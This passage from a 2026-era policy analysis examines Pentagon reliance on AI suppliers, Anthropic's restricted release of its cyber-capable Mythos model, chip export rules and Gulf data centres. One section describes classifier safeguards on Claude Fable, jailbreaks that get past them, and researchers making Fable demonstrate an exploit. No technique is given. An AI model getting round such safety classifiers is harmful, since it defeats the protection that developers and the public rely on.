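| 2 | 64% | 36% |
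| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 41% | 59% |

If fear of a designation reduces each developer's chance of insisting on its terms to 50 percent, the chance that at least one of four gives way rises to 94 percent. A higher figure in the last column means the government's supply is more secure but developers are less able to restrain it, so changing the number of suppliers cannot improve both.

Developers could try to refuse the Pentagon's terms jointly. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the concern was not confined to one company. But such an agreement among competitors might violate antitrust law, and any developer outside it could take the contract. A restriction can survive competition only if it binds the buyer, so Congress would have to write it into law. This would also meet Thayer's objection, because elected officials would be setting the limit.

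The Pentagon can remain technically dependent even with several suppliers, because two models may share a cloud and a software contractor, and a second model helps little without clearance. The Pentagon could keep a second model approved for each important task and run a sample of the work on both. Running a tenth of the work on both models at the same price would add about 10 percent to the cost of running them. Users would stay practiced with the second model, and comparing the results would show which functions would be lost in a switch.

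### Missile makers and Starlink

The US military has depended on a few companies before. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told industry executives that post-Cold War budgets would not support all of their companies. Many mergers followed, and by the Department of Defense's later count, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five, and the number of tactical missile suppliers from 13 to three. The Pentagon is the main customer for such weapons, so when it bought less, the market could support fewer firms. Its spending is a tiny part of AI developers' revenue, so it cannot change the size of their market in the same way, but it can decide how many of them have clearance.

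Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a closer parallel in some respects, because a private supplier did restrict military operations and Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. Starlink kept Ukrainian forces connected after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In early 2023 SpaceX said it had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

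| | US prime contractors | Starlink in Ukraine | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the product | The armed forces | SpaceX | The Pentagon or its contractors |
| Can the supplier stop it during use? | Usually not | Yes | No, on the evidence in California |
| What the buyer continues to need | Parts, repairs and technical data | Constant service | New models and support |
| Supplier's other customers | Few of comparable size | Many | Many |

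Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov after delivery, just as a manufacturer cannot switch off a missile. But like SpaceX, Anthropic had enough other customers that it could refuse a military one. The Starlink case supports the Pentagon's general fear of a supplier's veto, but it applies more to models that a developer hosts itself than to one installed on military systems. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX to supply Starlink to Ukraine. The contract made the service less dependent on Musk's goodwill but did not add a second supplier. When Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Ukrainian units at the front lost their connections.

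Most allied governments are closer to Ukraine's position than to the Pentagon's. They cannot threaten an American developer with the Defense Production Act, and their contracts are smaller. Either the developer or Washington could cut off their access. Anthropic's terms also protected Americans from mass surveillance, but not the citizens of allied states. A German or Japanese government would have to negotiate the same protection for its own people separately.

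## Anthropic's Mythos and selective access to a dangerous capability

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon formally labelled it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that many governments soon wanted to use. The company did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards good enough to keep criminals from using that ability.

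Within a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

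Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Apple, the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

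Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company chose about 150 more organisations in June. It selected organisations whose code, if successfully attacked, could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria favour the makers of widely used software, which spreads the benefit, since a repair to Linux also protects users in countries that never asked for access. Several of the launch partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, are also investors in Anthropic. This overlap is awkward for a company that decides whom to protect, although any sensible list would have included them.

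### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program must still write code that exploits it to break in, which is often harder. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on AI models' skill at finding and exploiting flaws, most of it about Mythos Preview. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch.

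Epoch concluded that the jump in exploitation was real, with Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is consistent with this finding. In its tests, Mythos continued the existing trend of improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles but improved much more on simulated multi-step attacks.

By early June, the first 50 or so Glasswing participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that the programme helped, but weak evidence that it needed Mythos, because participants were also spending far more on the search. If a company finds 100 flaws with a $1 million search and then 1,000 with a $10 million search using a newer model, the extra money could explain the whole increase. A fair test would give an older model the same budget and the same code.

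If Mythos was exceptional at exploiting flaws rather than finding them, the defenders denied access lost less than the headlines suggested, because they could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale. They still lost some help in setting priorities, since a working exploit shows a busy maintainer which flaws to repair first.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic began selling one model as two products. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved defenders. Classifiers check each exchange in Fable. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 has no block on cybersecurity requests and answers them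 itself.

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, may then unlock only those probably harmless requests. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers in a public bounty programme found none in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

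Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos, because the classifiers are programs separate from the model. The arrangement therefore depends on Anthropic's security as well as its choice of customers.

Anthropic has since begun to restrict access by customer rather than by model. In October it opened a verification programme through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, and it moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels. Benchmark scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* help to explain the change, because they show that a model on general sale had more of the dangerous skill beneath its safeguards than a restricted model did. In a test of rediscovering known flaws, Claude Opus 5.5, the model on general sale, scored 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, compared with 78.3 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

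### Who received access, and who decided

Access within the US government was uneven. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had blacklisted Anthropic. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American banks and power plants, did not have access. According to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), CISA received full access only in early June, and the White House had still not told the agency how to use the model.

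Anthropic quickly lost some of its freedom to choose who could use Mythos. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House opposed a plan in late April to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The larger expansion of 2 June followed weeks of talks with the government.

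Anthropic did not name the new participants. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, listed 15 countries. Nine are European (Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the other six are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. NATO and three South Korean companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, were also on the list. Canada's government confirmed that its Centre for Cyber Security had access, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

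Japan obtained access to Mythos through the US government. Its three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in May, and Japan's government asked the United States to give them access, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. On 2 June, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the government and some financial institutions now had access. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she credited an agreement between the two countries' finance ministries and described Anthropic as "a private company, at least in principle".

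The European Union waited longer for access to Mythos. Anthropic told the European Commission at the end of May that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides were still negotiating terms when the US government intervened.

On 12 June the government issued an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin,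 2026) reports that some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Preview version, but that ENISA was cut off.

| Recipient | Access | Who decided, so far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | 7 April | Anthropic |
| NSA | By 21 April | Not disclosed |
| Japan's government and some of its financial institutions | 2 June | Anthropic, after a deal between finance ministries |
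| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | 2 June | Anthropic, after talks with the US government |
| CISA | Early June | Anthropic and the US government |
| More than 100 US institutions, for Mythos 5 | From 26 June | The US government gave permission |
| ENISA, for Mythos 5 | By 10 September | Anthropic made the offer, and the US order interrupted it |

The June figure for American institutions comes from a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The US government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported in September that ENISA had begun testing the model.

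### How long did the head start last?

A seller can restrict access to a capability only until somebody else offers it without conditions, so how long the restriction lasts depends on how many rivals are close to matching the model. If each rival has a 10 percent chance every month of matching it and releasing the result without conditions, the restriction lasts ten months on average with one rival, less than four months with three, and about a month and a half with ten. This calculation treats the rivals as independent. In practice they learn from the same research and may match the model at around the same time, which would lengthen the average wait for the first.

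A rival that restricts its own model does not end the head start. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government has no such influence over Moonshot. AISI found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so it is reasonable to assume the head start had ended by then.

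| Group | Access began | Days until 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 7 April | 211 |
| Organisations added in June | 2 June | 155 |
| ENISA | By 10 September | About 55 |
| Everyone else | Never | 0 |

Some launch partners had used Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, which lengthens their head start. It is shortened because GLM-5.3, the open model that Lambert thought about as capable as Mythos, was available by mid-October at the latest, and because some users lost more than two weeks of access in the June suspension. Five to seven months is a fair estimate for the launch partners. On 2 June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class in six to twelve months. The first comparable model with open weights came out about five months later.

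Epoch instead measured a seven-month jump ahead of the earlier trend, on which the best models would have reached Mythos's level of exploitation in about November. By then anyone could download a roughly comparable model, so progress elsewhere had also been faster than the trend.

Whether the time was enough depends on how fast people can repair software. The first participants found an average of about 200 serious flaws each. A team that can check five flaws a week and ship repairs for them would need 40 weeks, but the launch partners had about 30 weeks at most. Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and repairing flaws as the bottleneck, and many participants now also use Mythos to write the repairs. Until customers install a published repair, attackers can use it to find the flaw, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed.

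Open release in April would have given defenders no head start and attackers a model much more capable than any other on sale. Selective release looks right by comparison, even if many of the repairs came late.

### The power to choose which states to protect

A country outside the programme still receives fixes for Windows or Linux, but it gets no help with software written only for its own tax office or banks. Katayama noted that Japanese financial institutions run an unusually large share of their systems on their own premises, so a programme limited to American software companies would have left much of their code unexamined. The reported list of countries includes none from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. A ministry there might have urgent flaws in its systems and no ally in the US Treasury to ask for help.

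Using Mythos also means giving up some secrecy. Anthropic requires most users to let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days, to detect misuse. When a government uses Mythos to search its own systems for weaknesses, those records show a foreign company where the weaknesses are. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that ENISA's negotiations covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems.

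Competition gave the Europeans some leverage. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model while Anthropic was still holding back, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Next Web reported that BNP Paribas and Mistral had started work on a European alternative. But each new supplier that makes Europe less dependent on Anthropic's decisions also makes it more likely that the capability will soon escape control, which would shorten the head start that selective access provides.

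In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, Tanabe (2026) treats the restriction as an early sign that AI models are becoming strategic assets. The Chinese government would find it hard to see Glasswing as purely defensive, because American intelligence agencies can use the same model to speed up their own hacking. Being shut out of the programme also gives it good reason to fund an equivalent. China still benefits from repairs to shared software, though some may close holes that its own spies were using.

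The June order is weak support for the obvious alternative, which is to let an elected government decide who gets access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The order came after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify some software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic says that several weaker models could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, barring foreigners from Fable did not keep that capability from them. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and there was something to fix, since it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

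Allies had the opposite complaint. According to a Financial Services Agency transcript, Katayama said on 16 June that three days of worldwide release might already have increased the risk, and that the Japanese government had received no precise official explanation. Without one, an ally cannot tell whether to prepare for new attacks or press for its access to be restored.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run work of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from states it turned down. But it could not overrule an American export order, so foreign governments would still need Washington's consent.

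### Models that stay inside the company

Before 7 April Mythos was an internal model, and officials knew about it because Anthropic told them. The company was then holding details of thousands of unrepaired software flaws. For many of them it published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without disclosing the details now. Intelligence agencies collect unrepaired flaws for espionage. Anthropic was collecting them so that they could be repaired, but a company with other intentions could build the same collection without telling anyone.

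A government without a model like Mythos may not know how vulnerable its systems are. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems during an official test, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Officials could run the test because Anthropic had given them access to the model.

After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give designated US agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing for testing them. This is an improvement, but the promise is voluntary and concerns testing before a broad release. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would never make such a release.

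State laws fill part of the gap. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws.

| Law | Takes effect | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
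| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, and undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. It has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others.

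These summaries give the state the developer's own assessment of its model, and the developer decides what that assessment covers. They do not let officials run the model. They are also three months apart, and Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 in less time than that, so a company could begin using a model and replace it between two summaries. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but Anthropic took in that much in less than 20 minutes at its April 2026 rate of revenue. Damage to a company's reputation would probably deter it more. Independent audits should produce better evidence, because an auditor has less reason to judge the model favorably, but Illinois will not require them until 2028.

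A developer can widen its lead over the state by using a model internally while officials wait for access. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made its protein designers about ten times as fast at some parts of drug design. If even part of its AI research sped up similarly, the next model would come sooner, and government testers would more often be examining a model the company had already replaced. CISA was in a similar position when it received Mythos Preview at about the time Anthropic launched its successor.

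To catch up, an agency needs access to the model, enough computing power to run it at scale, and specialists who know what to ask it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April. Other governments are even further behind. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't give allies a right to see them.

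## Chip exports, Gulf data centres and sovereign AI

Japan's banks got access to Mythos only after the American and Japanese finance ministries reached an agreement, and most governments have less to offer Washington than Japan does. A government with no frontier developer in its country can still decide how much of the AI it uses is under its own control, but each increase in control means spending more money, accepting less capable AI, or both.

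### Four degrees of control

| How the state gets AI | Who can cut off access | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a foreign company's service | The developer, its cloud provider or their government, within hours | Privacy of its data and any say over changes to the model |
| Hosts a foreign closed model at home | Whoever runs the servers can stop it, and the developer can refuse new versions | Money for a local data centre, and often a wait for the latest model |
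| Runs open weights on imported chips | Nobody can withdraw the weights, but the exporting country can refuse more chips | Several months of capability, and the cost of machines that stand idle |
| Builds the whole supply chain | Nobody, if the chain is complete | Huge sums, and years of work with weaker chips |

A state that buys a service gets the newest models and pays only for what it uses, but its access can end without warning, as it did for foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026.

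Hosting a model at home protects a state from being cut off only if the developer cannot access the servers. Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems. If OpenAI runs a model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the data stay in the country, but OpenAI can still stop the service. Even an installed copy becomes outdated, so the supplier regains leverage when the next version comes out.

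A state that uses open weights doesn't have to rely on the developer, but it must buy processors and keep them in use. A Saudi loan gives an idea of the cost. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a state fund agreed to lend Humain, the kingdom's AI company, up to $293 million for processors that will draw about 25 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes another Humain plan, which allows about 27,000 processors for 84 megawatts, or roughly 320 per megawatt. At that ratio the loan would buy about 8,000 processors. Spread over five years, each would cost about 84 cents an hour if it ran constantly, or $3.35 per hour of use if it ran a quarter of the time, excluding electricity, buildings and staff.

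A ministry that keeps outsiders off its machines for security pays more for each AI answer, because it can't sell idle computing time to customers elsewhere as a global cloud company can.

No state has the whole supply chain. China comes closest, but its foundries lack extreme-ultraviolet scanners, and the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Governments are paying for more control anyway. Chatham House, a London research institute, finds that fear of relying too much on foreign suppliers is pushing them towards domestic systems, even when these are more expensive or less mature. It thinks the AI market may divide among more countries as a result, though it calls its conclusions speculative. The forecast is more convincing for applications than for frontier models, because a smaller country can adapt a model for its hospitals or army without paying to train one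 from scratch.

### South Korea's national models

South Korea has gone further than most countries in developing its own AI. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as SK Telecom, LG and Naver, to develop national models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's team, whose model read images with a component that used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry wanted models built without any foreign weights. That standard is stricter than a government needs if it only wants to be safe from a cut-off, since nobody could have taken the Qwen weights back. But a component trained elsewhere may have hidden faults, and a team that borrows one does not learn to make it.

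The models that meet the standard still run on American processors. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 of them to South Korea, about 50,000 for the government's programmes and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If Washington stopped these sales, Korean ministries could keep using their current models on the machines they had, but would struggle to train much better models.

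South Korea has an unusual defence against a chip embargo. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that Nvidia's processors need, and Seoul could withhold it. Doing so would deprive SK Hynix of sales to Nvidia, so the threat is useful mainly as a deterrent. France can offer Mistral's models, but Mistral trains and runs them on Nvidia's processors. Europe's best equivalent to Korean memory is ASML's scanners, and the Dutch government, not the French one, licenses their export.

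### What the Gulf states promised and received

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and land, and want to become large suppliers of computing as well as users. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), the chief executive of G42, the leading Emirati AI company, described AI services as a possible export business.

Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. At Humain's ratio of power to processors, 5 gigawatts would power about 1.6 million processors. G42, which the Emirati national security adviser controls, leads the project with American partners that include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The first phase,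 Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion.

In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The deal therefore took a rich customer away from Chinese suppliers and brought Emirati money into American infrastructure, in addition to giving Washington a promise to guard the chips.

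Approval came much later than the announcement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors or the equivalent, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. The department attached security and reporting requirements. At Humain's ratio of power to processors, 35,000 processors need about 110 megawatts, so G42's licence covered just over half of the first 200 megawatts of its campus.

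On 10 July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI, received the same exemption. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) notes that the UAE became the first Arab state in A:5, the group of countries that get Washington's most favourable export treatment. Saudi Arabia did not get this status and still needs licences.

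| | Plans | US approval | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW, with a first phase of 1 GW | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025, then licence-free purchases from July 2026 | Two buildings for 200 MW complete, with commissioning under way |
| Saudi Arabia | A 250 MW data-centre project, up to 84 MW with Nvidia, and grid connections for up to 1 GW | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 | AMD processors in service, and loans for further chips and power lines |

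*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) and *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (MEED, 2026) report the Emirati progress, and the second also covers a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman. The 200 megawatts completed at the campus are 4 percent of its planned capacity, and finishing construction does not mean that a computing cluster is operating there.

Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. In August, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that AMD's processors were serving customers (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). The same month, Humain enlarged one data-centre project from 50 to 250 megawatts, to be finished in phases (Asharq Al-Awsat, *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW*, 2026). Humain's plan with Nvidia sets aside 50 of its 84 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia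 deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026), so computers in Saudi Arabia do not always add to the country's own supply of AI.

### Loyalty, leverage and missiles

The Commerce Department justified the July exemption partly by the UAE's help in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, according to a longer version of Freifeld's report. Access to chips had become a reward for helping in a war, a much broader test than whether an ally could keep the chips out of Chinese hands. ServerNews, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that Emirati leaders had cultivated people close to President Trump, and that investors from the region, some of them Emirati, had announced a $500 million investment in a cryptocurrency company from which Trump drew income. This account raises a possible conflict of interest but does not show that the investment decided the matter. Still, a state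 that met every security condition but had no such connections might reasonably worry about being given lower priority.

The exemption also leaves Washington with leverage. According to ServerNews, G42 can buy chips freely for at least nine months, while the campus will take years to fill. If relations worsen, the UAE can keep the chips it already has, but most of the campus would be empty.

The war showed that data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the plan, and four of them expected a network of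 data centres across the country instead of one huge campus. The officials were also considering air defences, underground halls and sites inside mountains for military data. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

Spreading data centres out makes it harder to destroy them all in one attack, but it leaves more sites to guard against missiles and theft. The Gulf's computing is cheap for the United States to finance, because others pay for much of it, but it is hard to defend. The UAE obtained American chips partly through its close military ties with Washington, and those ties helped make its data centres a target.

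### Selling H200s to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule |
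| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review begins for chips of the H200's class |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are |
| 19 November 2026 | New limits on remote use take effect, and the Diffusion Rule formally ends |

The January 2026 rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence to ship certain chips from the United States to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions. A chip must stay below set limits on computing power and memory speed. Its seller must show that American customers will not have to wait, and an American laboratory must test each shipment. For any given product, China may receive at most half the computing power that American customers receive, so 600,000 H200s for China would require 1.2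 million for the United States. The chips must also pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of refusal.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong despite US approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). American reluctance does not seem to have been the main cause, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

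Beijing was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, even though they were short of computing power. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

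Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why. At an assumed $30,000 each, those sales would amount to 80,000 chips. That is much closer to the number delivered to Chinese companies than to the 600,000 in storage, so the 600,000 figure may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or it may be too high.

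### The new limits on remote use

A Chinese company could also rent American chips in another country, since the older rules mainly controlled where the hardware went and who bought it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this route. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The recommendation systems of retailers and social media companies are exempt.

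Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million processor-hours to train V3 on chips of similar speed. At the same efficiency, 760 H200s could do that in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of V3's size abroad under the limit, though slowly, but not a 2026 frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings.

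Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a company in Jakarta that bought its chips legally for local customers needs American permission before it rents more of them to Alibaba than the limit allows.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption may reduce smuggling, because the US government can punish Amazon more easily than an obscure foreign buyer. It also steers these countries towards renting computing power from the American companies that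 already dominate the cloud market, and makes it harder for them to run open weights on their own chips.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the accompanying press release, attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS announcement of its own rule. Together with the reported pressure to approve H200 sales faster, this suggests that the administration was divided over how strict to be.

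### The American AI Exports Program

The United States restricts exports to some buyers while promoting them to others. On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. In October 2025 the department began asking companies for advice on the program's design.

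Gertz and Kilcrease favour using export controls to hold back China's frontier AI while encouraging other countries to build on American infrastructure, with basic safety and security conditions attached. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, also want American systems to spread, but think broad controls get in the way because buyers in poorer countries plan their digital infrastructure years ahead and will avoid a supplier whose rules keep changing. The table of policy changes supports their point about changing rules. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a Malaysian company faced a new worldwide licensing system, a promise not to enforce it, and then a licence requirement aimed at Malaysia and four other countries.

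A complete American package also does little for a government that fears dependence, because Washington could cut off every layer at once. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, offered reassurance at a summit in India, saying "They build it; it's yours." Under the November rule this is not fully true, because the owner of a data centre still needs American permission to take on certain customers. Muhaj and Kennedy propose that local companies take over deployment and applications while the United States keeps advanced computing, core models and security standards. Local companies would earn more and have a reason to defend the arrangement at home, but the United States would keep the most important controls.

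### Do strict limits preserve a lead?

The case for strict limits on chip exports starts from China's shortage of computing power. China has received only about a tenth of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and Huawei ships far fewer processors than Nvidia.

Despite this large difference in hardware, China's best models are only months behind the best closed models. Chinese companies may have kept up partly by renting chips abroad, in which case the older controls were a weaker test of chip restrictions than they looked. A shortage of chips probably restricts the use of models more than their training. A company can concentrate its processors on one training run for a few months, but it needs them all the time to serve hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of agents on research or cyberattacks. If so, the controls slow China's deployment of AI and its exports of AI services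 even when they barely delay its best model.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Muhaj and Kennedy add that lost sales leave less money for American research. The loss is currently small, since China bought $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter, about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for that quarter. Without restrictions from either government, Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more.

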